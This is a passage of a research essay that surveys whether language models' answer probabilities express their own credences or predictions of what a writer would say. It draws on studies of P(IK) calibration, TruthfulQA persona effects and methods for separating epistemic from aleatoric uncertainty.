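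This training also uses the log loss, so the best prediction is again a share, but here it is the share of the model's own answers that are correct, rather than the share of texts that continue in a certain way. In this case it is 20/30, or 0.67. P(IK) estimates correctness because that is its training target, and it doesn't predict a writer because nobody writes "I know" in this set-up.

P(IK) is about how someone would mark the model's answers, so it is still not a credence in an answer such as Canberra, which would be about Australia. In case A, the correct P(IK) is 0.80, although the model's credence in Canberra is 1. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from Owain Evans in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it has no idea what a composite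 number is.

The argument about the log loss applies to questions like those in the training data. To see what happens elsewhere, the researchers trained one version of the 52B model on trivia alone and another on four tasks, and tested both on a fifth task that neither had trained on. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
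| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, so it had learned something that applies beyond trivia. It was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On Lambada it gave uniformly low probabilities and had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5. A high AUROC on a new task therefore doesn't show that a P(IK) of 0.67 means a two-in-three chance of answering correctly.

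P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the model had been trained on questions without any. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised P(IK), and short ones raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On maths problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK). Misleading hints also raised it, but by less than hints that led to the correct answer. Hints copied from a different problem lowered it.

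### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

P(IK) could be high only because a question is easy. A judge who knows nothing about a particular model can still tell that more people know the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a related shortcut. If a model makes more mistakes in history, a classifier can predict many of its errors by recognising history questions. It will then predict wrong answers to questions about Abraham Lincoln even if the model answers them correctly. The results with articles and hints don't rule out such explanations, since an outside judge could also see that an article contains the answer.

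Kadavath and colleagues addressed this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining texts. They trained each to predict its own success on trivia, then picked out test questions that only one of them answered correctly. These are the average values of P(IK):

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
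| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer, and the general difficulty of the questions can't explain this. But the differences are only about 6 points. They also might not reflect access to the model's own memory, because a model trained on A's record could learn that A is good at a particular topic, such as sport.

The second experiment controlled for this by training both models on each model's record. At predicting B's success, B achieved an AUROC of 0.872 and A achieved 0.846. At predicting A's success, both achieved 0.863. So B had a small advantage in predicting itself, and A had none.

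Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested larger models and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own success. Given only an MMLU question, Llama 3 70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy after training, while Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's success, reached 78.2%. When the models could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. The researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, which is a problem for the idea that P(True) depends on a model's special access to its own beliefs.

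Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary tests can hide a model's self-knowledge. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal states or those of another model reading the same question. Over whole tests, the model's own states were usually no better for predicting this than the other model's. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so signs that one model knew the answer were also good evidence about the other. Where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths problems.

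This pattern makes sense if P(IK) partly reflects whether the model recalls a fact. Which facts a model remembers depends on its particular training, while a difficult calculation tends to be difficult for any model of similar ability. This explanation also fits the small differences between A and B, which likewise came from trivia questions on which the two disagreed. P(IK) therefore probably measures mostly difficulty that models share and, to a modest extent, what the particular model remembers.

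Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour has also produced mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither was better at predicting itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

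Someone who only wants to know which answers to trust can use a different model to judge them. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3 8B model on the records of eight models, and it predicted whether their answers were correct more accurately than separate classifiers trained on one model each. On MMLU, it also did better than the much larger Llama 3 70B's own confidence scores. Its output can be an excellent estimate of whether Llama's answer is correct, but it can't be Llama's credence because it comes from a different network.

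## Changing the writer while the facts stay fixed

We can test the two readings by keeping a question fixed, changing only the cues about who is writing, and checking whether the probability of the answer changes. For example, the text might suggest that either a geographer or someone bluffing is about to name the capital of Australia. If the probability of "Canberra" is a credence, it should be the same in both cases because the capital doesn't depend on the writer, but if it is a prediction of what the writer will say, it should differ.

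Naming an expert author raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.80 to 0.98 in case A, where the model is certain of the capital but unsure about the writer. It changes nothing in case B, where the model is certain about the writer but unsure of the capital. Suppose the prompt instead names a careless quiz player, who writes "Canberra" with probability 0.38 if it is the capital and 0.20 if it isn't. The probability then falls to 0.38 in case A and to 0.80 × 0.38 + 0.20 × 0.20, or about 0.34, in case B.

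| | No named writer | Expert | Careless player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prediction, case A | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Prediction, case B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Naming an expert as the writer distinguishes case A from case B, but it can't distinguish case B from a credence, because the two readings agree when the writer is informed and honest. Separating those two requires a writer who would probably get the answer wrong, such as the careless player. If someone tries several expert authors and the probability never moves, this is almost no evidence for the credence reading, since the model may have been predicting an expert's answer from the start.

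The expert is still useful for finding out what the model has learned about Australia. In both cases the expert's number is within 0.02 of the model's credence, which is 1 in case A and 0.80 in case B.

### What else a new writer changes

A prompt that introduces a new writer usually changes other things too, and it may add instructions. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.20 to the right answer and 0.60 to a popular wrong one, and we then add that the writer is a cautious professor who says "no comment" when unsure. If the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.30, with 0.60 on "no comment", the model gives the wrong answer half as often, but the right answer is still a third as likely as the wrong one. We can avoid this problem by giving every writer the same permission to abstain, or by comparing the two answers only with each other.

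Changing the writer can also change what the question means. In a book of superstitions, the correct answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" is seven years of bad luck. Every version of the prompt should therefore make clear that the question is about literal fact.

Adding a passage full of conspiracy theories to the prompt could make similar phrases more probable even if the model represents no writer at all. To check for this, we can use the same passage twice, once as the writer's own opinion and once as something the writer quotes as nonsense. An odd prompt might also make a model worse at everything, so the test needs some questions that a conspiracy theorist and a professor should answer the same way, such as what mops are for.

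The added text might even be evidence about the world, so a credence could reasonably change in response to it. This is the hardest alternative to rule out, and the early experiments weren't designed to do so.

### A professor and a conspiracy theorist

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They gave the questions to the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) after several introductions. One presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, with instructions to avoid common myths. Another opened with three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. The other introductions looked like a trivia quiz, an online chat or a blog post. They also asked the questions with no introduction.

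Human judges counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They counted an answer as informative if it was potentially relevant to the question.

| Introduction | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
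| Trivia quiz | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The share of true answers to identical questions ranged from 12.5% to 58.1%, but this gives only limited support to the writer reading, because the professor was also instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Compared with the quiz, his introduction raised the share of true answers by 38 percentage points, mostly through abstaining, and the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 3 points.

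The conspiracy theorist introduction is better evidence because it lowered the share of true and informative answers, from 18.2% to 10.9%, without any instruction about abstaining. The model may still have been copying the tone of the three examples.

The choice of questions made the quiz look worse than it should. For 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues had tested drafts on the same model, with the quiz introduction in front, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.60 for the professor, 0.28 for the quiz and 0.16 for the conspiracy theorist, so the order is the same without that selection. We also can't tell how far the probabilities moved, because the model always wrote its most probable next token, and an answer could disappear from the results when its probability dropped only from 0.51 to 0.49.

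### Larger models and popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* is better known for finding that larger models generally gave fewer true answers than smaller ones in the same family. After the quiz introduction, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters to 20.4% for the one with 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

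The writer reading explains this easily. A larger model predicts its training text better, and that text repeats the superstition. If the model's answers expressed credences, we would expect them to improve with size, because a larger model should also have learned more facts.

However, the small models' answers were often true only because they said nothing of substance, as in the mirror example. Where the smallest model gave such answers, the largest gave informative but false ones. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%.

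A second version of the test avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues took a fixed set of true and false answers to each question and measured the probability of each as a continuation, without showing the model the options. The score is the true answers' share of the total:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}}p(a\mid \text{question})}{\sum_{a\ \text{true}}p(a\mid \text{question})+\sum_{a\ \text{false}}p(a\mid \text{question})}$$

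Larger models did worse here too, and none did significantly better than guessing. Empty answers can't explain these results, although competition between wordings still affects the score.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the form of the questions caused the problem by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China, but it correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the problem was specific to the misconceptions.

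Kadavath and colleagues then gave their own base models the same questions with the answers listed as lettered options. Performance no longer fell as models got larger, and the large models' probabilities were well calibrated. Switching to another developer's models probably doesn't explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model showed the downward trend when the options were hidden.

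On the credence reading, the letters removed the competition between wordings and let the model express what it had learned. On the writer reading, the new format also changed the implied writer, because a question followed by lettered options and "Answer:" looks like an exam, and published exams usually come with the right answers. We could separate these explanations by keeping the letters and changing only the source, presenting the same question once as part of a published exam and once as a quiz on a conspiracy forum. On either explanation, a model that repeats a superstition in a free-form answer may still have learned that the superstition is false.

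The trend no longer holds. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again beyond a certain point. Lin and colleagues record a similar recovery in the largest versions of several later models. One of these was Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality scientific sources. Such filtering changes which writers a model learns to predict, but the later models differed in other ways too.

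### Mistakes in the prompt

A prompt can also reveal a careless writer through its mistakes, without describing the writer. One example is Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on public code. Lin and colleagues cite the Codex paper (Chen et al., 2021) for the finding that such models learn to produce buggy code. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) adds that Codex is more likely to write poor or vulnerable code when the programmer's existing code is too. On their account, the model picks up the programmer's pattern of errors as well as the programmer's goal.

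This behaviour is hard to explain as a change in credence. A bug in one function is good evidence that the same programmer will make another mistake, but it is no evidence that buggy code in the next function would work.

Halawi and colleagues studied the effect with classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They used 14 datasets and gave models up to 40 labelled examples before each test item. In one condition all the labels were correct, and in another they were consistently swapped, so that, for example, every positive sentence was labelled "negative". With 40 examples, the swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was following the pattern rather than choosing wrong labels at random.

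Consistently swapped labels, however, could come from someone who uses "negative" to mean what others call positive, which would make the labels correct in that person's usage. No consistent redefinition like this fits two other conditions, in which accuracy also fell. Compared with correct labels, accuracy was 12 points lower when half the examples had correct labels and half had swapped ones, and 15 points lower when the labels were random. Those prompts also make the task less clear, which could account for part of the loss.

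### Colours that texts misreport

Even informed and honest writers leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend give the example of green bananas, which draws on research by Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *The World of an Octopus*, reports that "green banana" is over four times as common in books as "yellow banana". Nobody who writes "green banana" believes that bananas are typically green.

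Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, then compared the results with the predictions of GPT-2 and two other families of small models. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with counts of colour words in books and only 0.40 with people's judgements.

The finding didn't hold for larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models sentences beginning "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colours. With five examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model chose the typical colour for 82% of the objects that have only one. Counting words in books gave the typical colour for 44%. As GPT-3 and Google's PaLM grew, their predictions came to match people's judgements better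 than they matched the word counts.

This result fits both the credence reading and the writer reading. Someone who writes that most bananas have a certain colour will write "yellow". The counts of "green banana" come from other kinds of sentence, so a model that relied on them predicted this writer badly. Five examples raised the largest PaLM model's score from 53% to 81%, perhaps because they showed a writer stating ordinary colours.

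We could turn this into a test by adding a second sentence, such as "At the market she noticed a" followed by a colour and "banana". A good predictor should give "green" a higher probability there than in the sentence about most bananas, and a single credence about the colour of bananas can't produce both probabilities.

### Could the writer be evidence about the world?

A defender of the credence reading can accept all these shifts and deny that they are evidence against it. People change their minds when they read things. If a model reads three confident answers from a conspiracy theorist, perhaps its credence in the official account falls, and the lower token probability correctly reflects that.

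Learning who is about to answer a question is usually no evidence about what the answer is. If we hear that a geographer will name the capital of Australia, we have no reason to change our confidence that it is Canberra until she speaks. Other context can be evidence, such as a news article before the question that contains the answer, and then both the credence and the prediction should change.

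The size of a shift matters too. When a credence that the capital is Canberra falls from 0.80 to 0.38, the odds fall from 4 to about 0.61. By Bayes' theorem, new text justifies that drop only if it is about 6.5 times as probable when the capital is somewhere else as when it is Canberra. A forum post that names Sydney as the capital might meet this standard, but a post with bad spelling and a wrong answer about vampires would not. The prompts in a test should therefore leave out any claim about the fact in question.

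A further check is to follow the forum posts with the player's answer and then an atlas entry in the same text. If the posts lowered the model's credence in Canberra, the probability of "Canberra" should drop in the atlas entry as well. If the model gives "Canberra" 0.38 in the player's answer and 0.98 in the atlas entry, the posts have affected only its prediction about the player. GPT-3's story about Pat and the vacuum chamber, which Andreas reported, was an informal case of this. The model predicted Pat's mistaken expectation and then had the narrator correct it.

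Joshi and colleagues changed the apparent writer by training instead of prompting. They suggest that models group truthful sources by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and learn a "truthful persona" that covers many topics. To check this, they trained Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164.

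According to an automatic judge, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated (an answer about blood types contains no information about the climate), so the training can't have worked by supplying the missing facts. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help.

If Alpaca's answers expressed its credences, it is hard to see why training on blood types would change its credence about the climate. If they express a prediction about a writer, the training could have taught the model to expect a more careful one. Alternatively, the model may have learned to deny things, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and, as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from another set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the human judges'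 score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

### Telling the model the fact

The simplest way to stop the writer from being evidence about a fact is to state the fact in the prompt. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assertion and Belief*, a study of Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because a person who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The oddity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a page.

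The study covered 12 current models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families. The researchers first asked the models whether it makes sense for a speaker called Robin to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, she asserts this sincerely. In another, a teacher has asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The models accepted the sentence more often when Robin was reading, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 points with reasoning off.

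Their controls deal with two of the problems above. Acceptance of an ordinary, coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without it, so the classroom scene didn't make the models accept everything. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin isn't reading the first half, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. The models were mostly responding to whether she was asserting the claim or reading it.

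The researchers then described 12 situations, varying the fact, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. Each model rated how likely she was to say each of four things, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to 1. These are the averages for the smallest Qwen model, with reasoning on, in three situations where the claim is true. The side gate stands in for the 50 claims tested:

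| Robin's evidence and belief | "It's closed" | "It isn't closed" | "I don't know whether it's closed" | "It's closed, but I don't believe that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looked closed, and she believes it is | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| She has no evidence and no view | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| It looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The prompt makes clear in every row that the gate is closed, but the model's probability for "It's closed" still falls from 0.97 to 0.05 as Robin's state of mind changes. Evidence about the world therefore can't explain the fall. The last row also separates Robin's belief from her evidence. She has seen that the gate is closed, but the model predicts that she will say what she believes instead. Nearly all the models treated this as something she could say.

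The same Qwen model accounted less well for what Robin was doing. When she believes the gate is open but someone asks her to read aloud notes that describe it as closed, the model gave a probability of only 0.13 to "It's closed" and 0.70 to "It isn't closed".

These numbers are ratings that post-trained models wrote out, not token probabilities. They show that current models can distinguish a fact from a speaker's belief when the prompt states both, but not that the probability of an ordinary answer depends on a similar calculation.

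Another result suggests that any such calculation is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models each sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. An ideal predictor would infer a speaker's situation using the same estimates it uses to predict what the speaker will say. The models often failed to do this. They accepted that "It's closed, but I don't believe that" might come from situations in which they had expected Robin not to say it. This happened in 27% to 58% of such situations with reasoning on, depending on the model family, and less often without reasoning.

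The models' written reasoning suggests why. Qwen and Claude named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, and models usually rejected the sentence by citing a rule about assertion. They had apparently learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. So the writer reading correctly predicts that these models' expectations change with the speaker, but the full sum over writers and facts remains an idealisation.

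### Does the model also have an estimate of the truth?

If a probability changes when the prompt changes the writer but not the facts or the evidence for them, it isn't simply a credence in the answer. The model may still have an estimate of the truth. In case A, the probability of "Canberra" ranges from 0.38 to 0.98 even though the model is certain of the capital throughout. Researchers have to look inside a real network to find out whether it contains something like that fixed certainty.

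Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It takes the network's internal state after an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally converts the final state into token probabilities, which gives a provisional answer at that layer. In the early layers, GPT-J's provisional answers were about equally accurate after correct and swapped labels. The two accuracies diverged around the thirteenth layer, and from then on the answers after swapped labels became steadily less accurate.

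Switching off every layer after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's accuracy with swapped labels from 37% to 48%. With correct labels, accuracy changed little, from 66% to 64%. Much of the effect came from a few attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier parts of the text. When the researchers removed five heads that copied labels from the examples, the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels shrank by an average of 39%.

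Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model in this situation encodes the right answer but imitates the wrong one. The results partly fit this, since the intermediate layers favoured the right label more often than the output did. But even with the later layers switched off, GPT-J was right 64% of the time after correct examples and 48% of the time after swapped ones. An estimate of the truth that didn't depend on the writer would have been equally accurate in both conditions. Switching off the later layers also helped much less in the two other models for which the study gives averages, with gains of about 3 points for GPT-2 XL and 1 point for GPT-NeoX.

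Joshi and colleagues found a clearer separation in a toy arithmetic setting. They invented operators that each had two possible meanings and labelled one meaning true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false one (subtraction). Some authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones. The researchers trained a small network on equations that each began with the author's name, then tested it on authors whose training equations never included one of the operators.

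The network predicted that a truthful author would use the true meaning of the new operator and that an untruthful author would use the false one. But just before it answered, its internal state contained both results. A simple classifier could recover the true answer 93% of the time for the most untruthful author, and the false answer 79% of the time for the most truthful author. Classifiers trained to recover the result of an unrelated operation were right only 48% and 24% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author.

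A shift in the output can therefore hide an answer that the network has already computed. It is less clear whether the network had an estimate of the truth. The researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so the network could have stored the two results as what each group of authors writes, without marking either as correct. In a large model, an estimate of the truth would have to separate true statements from false ones in the same way regardless of who is writing, even on questions that usually reliable writers get wrong.

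## Separating disagreement among writers from the model's own ignorance

When a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, the other 0.20 may come from writers who give different answers or from a fact the model hasn't learned. The probabilities of all the answers can be identical in these two cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two, and we need another measurement.

Statisticians similarly distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is variation that further training could not remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what a model has failed to learn. The uncertainty in case A is aleatoric because nothing in the text reveals which kind of writer will answer. In case B it is epistemic because the model could still learn the capital.

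*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at X-rays and puts the chance that a bone needs a cast at 50%. These scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. The model is calibrated in both cases, and having one doctor label each scan can't distinguish them, because half the labels are "cast" in each. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree about half the scans in the first case and none in the second.

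Uncertainty scores can mislead when they don't separate disagreement among writers from the model's own ignorance. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question has several valid answers, models' correct answers get higher uncertainty scores and so look more like mistakes. When a question is ambiguous, a model may instead settle on one interpretation and look confident. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or not.

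Researchers also disagree about the terms. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty caused by ambiguous input, while *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) defines it as uncertainty among several valid answers. Neither definition quite covers writers who make mistakes. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended conversation. For a question like the one about Australia, we can avoid most of this disagreement by asking only whether the spread comes from the writers or from the model's ignorance.

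### Asking for a second answer

Suppose two independently chosen writers are asked for the capital of Australia. In case A, each writes "Canberra" with probability 0.80, independently of the other, so both write it with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. In case B, both writers know the capital, so they always give the same answer, and both write "Canberra" with probability 0.80.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this difference into two measures. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability that the first writer gives answer *y*, and $p(y\mid y)$ its probability that the second writer gives *y* after the first has done so. Then

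$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big],\qquad C(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)}$$

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First writer says "Canberra" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both say "Canberra" | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Second says it, given that the first did | 0.80 | 1 |
| Epistemic variance, *V* | 0 | 0.16 |
| Corrected confidence, *C* | 1 | 0.80 |

*V* estimates the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true share of writers who give the answer. In case B that share is 1 if the capital is Canberra and 0 if it isn't, so the gap is 0.20 with probability 0.80 and 0.80 with probability 0.20. The average squared gap is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.16. In case A the model's probability equals the true share, so the gap is 0.

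*C* equals the model's credence in Canberra in both cases. Let *k* be that credence and *h* the probability that a writer gives the answer if it is correct, and suppose that no writer gives it if it is wrong. Then one writer gives the answer with probability $hk$ and two writers both give it with probability $h^2k$, so $p(y\mid y)=h$. Dividing $hk$ by $h$ cancels the writers' unreliability and leaves $C=k$.

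The two writers must be independent. If the same person answers twice in case A, a correct first answer suggests that the person is careful, which raises the probability of a second correct answer to about 0.89. *C* then falls to 0.89, even though the model is certain of the capital. The same thing happens if the answers come from different members of one forum and the model is uncertain whether its members are careful. The method measures ignorance about what writers would say, which includes ignorance about what sort of writers they are.

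### Training a model on pairs

Most training text contains only one answer per question, so Johnson and colleagues train models on pairs of independent answers, showing the model the first when it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who copies a neighbour's answer only when unsure of their own. They prove that if a model is calibrated at predicting pairs, its *V* is correct on average over the inputs it can't tell apart. A small *V* then means that the model's probability is close to the true one for most of those inputs. If such a model gives many coins a 0.50 chance of heads with a *V* of 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins must have a true chance between 0.40 and 0.60.

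The researchers first tested the method on images that over 50 people had each labelled. The task was to predict how the labels would divide, so a good method has to distinguish images that people find ambiguous from images the model can't recognise. The best pair model predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. A group of eight separately trained networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of ignorance, predicted 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by scrambling the images and adding classes, the group still predicted 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The pair model predicted 0.153 on the harder task, and its actual error was 0.150.

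A second experiment used language. The researchers trained a small network on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each with two randomly chosen true statements about the digit. Early digits came up more often, so the network learned those and not the later ones. These are some of its results for digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned:

| Statement | Probability of the statement | *C* | Share of the ten digits it fits |
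|---|---|---|---|
| "That's an even number" | 0.025 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "That's the number six" | 0.010 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The probabilities of the statements are tiny because there are many true things to say about a digit. *C* removes most of that variation, and for the first three statements it is close to the credence of someone with no idea what the digit is. The last value is too high for that, so either the correction is imperfect or the network had some reason to favour six. For some malformed statements, *C* was far above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Still, across 3,000 digits, filtering statements by how far *C* was from 1 generally removed false ones at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement among samples.

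Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, later adapted the method to predictions of continuous quantities, such as wind tunnel measurements. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues later generalised it from two answers per question to any number. Two answers show how much the true share of writers who would give a particular answer varies among inputs that the model can't distinguish, and more answers show the shape of that variation. All these versions require multiple independent answers per question. A company could collect these for fine-tuning by asking several experts each question, but it couldn't easily do so for an entire pretraining dataset.

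### Asking an ordinary model twice

Someone who can't retrain a model can still put an answer in the prompt, present it as another writer's, and ask the question again. In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterative prompting* as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. A natural way to summarise how much a second answer depends on the first is their mutual information, the number of bits that one answer gives about the other:

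$$I(Y_1;Y_2)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}p(y_1,y_2)\log_2\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

If the only other answer is "Sydney", this quantity is 0 in case A and 0.72 bits in case B, which is all the uncertainty in a split of 0.80 to 0.20. It also takes fairly little computation to estimate. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes a more traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between an answer and the model's parameters. The paper mainly uses a measure based on variance instead, because nobody has a practical way to estimate that mutual information for large language models.

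The main problem is that a model may repeat an answer merely because the prompt contains it. Suppose that in case A a model copies the earlier answer 30% of the time and otherwise predicts correctly. After one "Canberra", the probability of another is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86. *C* falls from 1 to 0.93 and the mutual information rises from 0 to about 0.06 bits, which wrongly indicates that the model is slightly ignorant of the fact.

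Pair training solves this problem by making copying useful only when the model has something to learn from the first answer. This requires the two answers in each training pair to come from independent sources. Foglia and colleagues prove that if the second answer is a duplicate of the first, the method measures total uncertainty. The model then learns to copy every time, and *V* is 0.16 in both case A and case B. Ordinary text falls between independent pairs and duplicates, because some repeated answers come from independent sources and others from one writer repeating a point.

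Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to make the repeated text look like an independent source. They gave the model an unfinished passage followed by one of its own likely next tokens, the marker that separates documents, and the unfinished passage again. They did this for each of several likely tokens and recorded the lowest entropy among the model's new predictions. If one of the added tokens made the model much more certain, they took this as a sign that its original uncertainty came from ignorance.

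They checked the results by seeing whether a larger model was nearly certain of the next token or about as uncertain as the small one. For LLaMA 7B, the test separated these two cases with an AUROC of 0.71 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters, compared with 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. Without any document marker, the test did no better than the entropy. It also failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat everything in the prompt verbatim. The researchers suspect this is because Pythia's training marked document boundaries differently.

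It is less clear whether current models copy selectively. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* cites 2024 work in which models copied from the prompt more when they lacked knowledge, but not when there were many valid answers. But *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question from three models, and found that a misleading passage often made all or nearly all of a model's answers wrong. If a prompt can also change a model's answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, the change doesn't show ignorance.

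One could measure blind copying with questions on which independent writers have no reason to agree, such as their favourite colour. If the probability of "blue" rises from 0.30 to 0.51 after an unrelated person answers "blue", the model copies 30% of the time. Removing that share from the 0.86 in case A gives (0.86 − 0.30)/0.70, which is 0.80 again. This correction assumes that the model copies equally often on both kinds of question, so the correction should be checked on facts the model certainly knows.

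### Comparing a small model with a larger one

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also used a method that avoids copying because it never gives the model an answer. If a small model is uncertain about the next word and a much larger one isn't, the small model's uncertainty probably reflects ignorance. For example, there is essentially one right continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in", and a larger model is more likely to give it a high probability. Many continuations of "Vänern is" are reasonable, so a larger model will be uncertain too.

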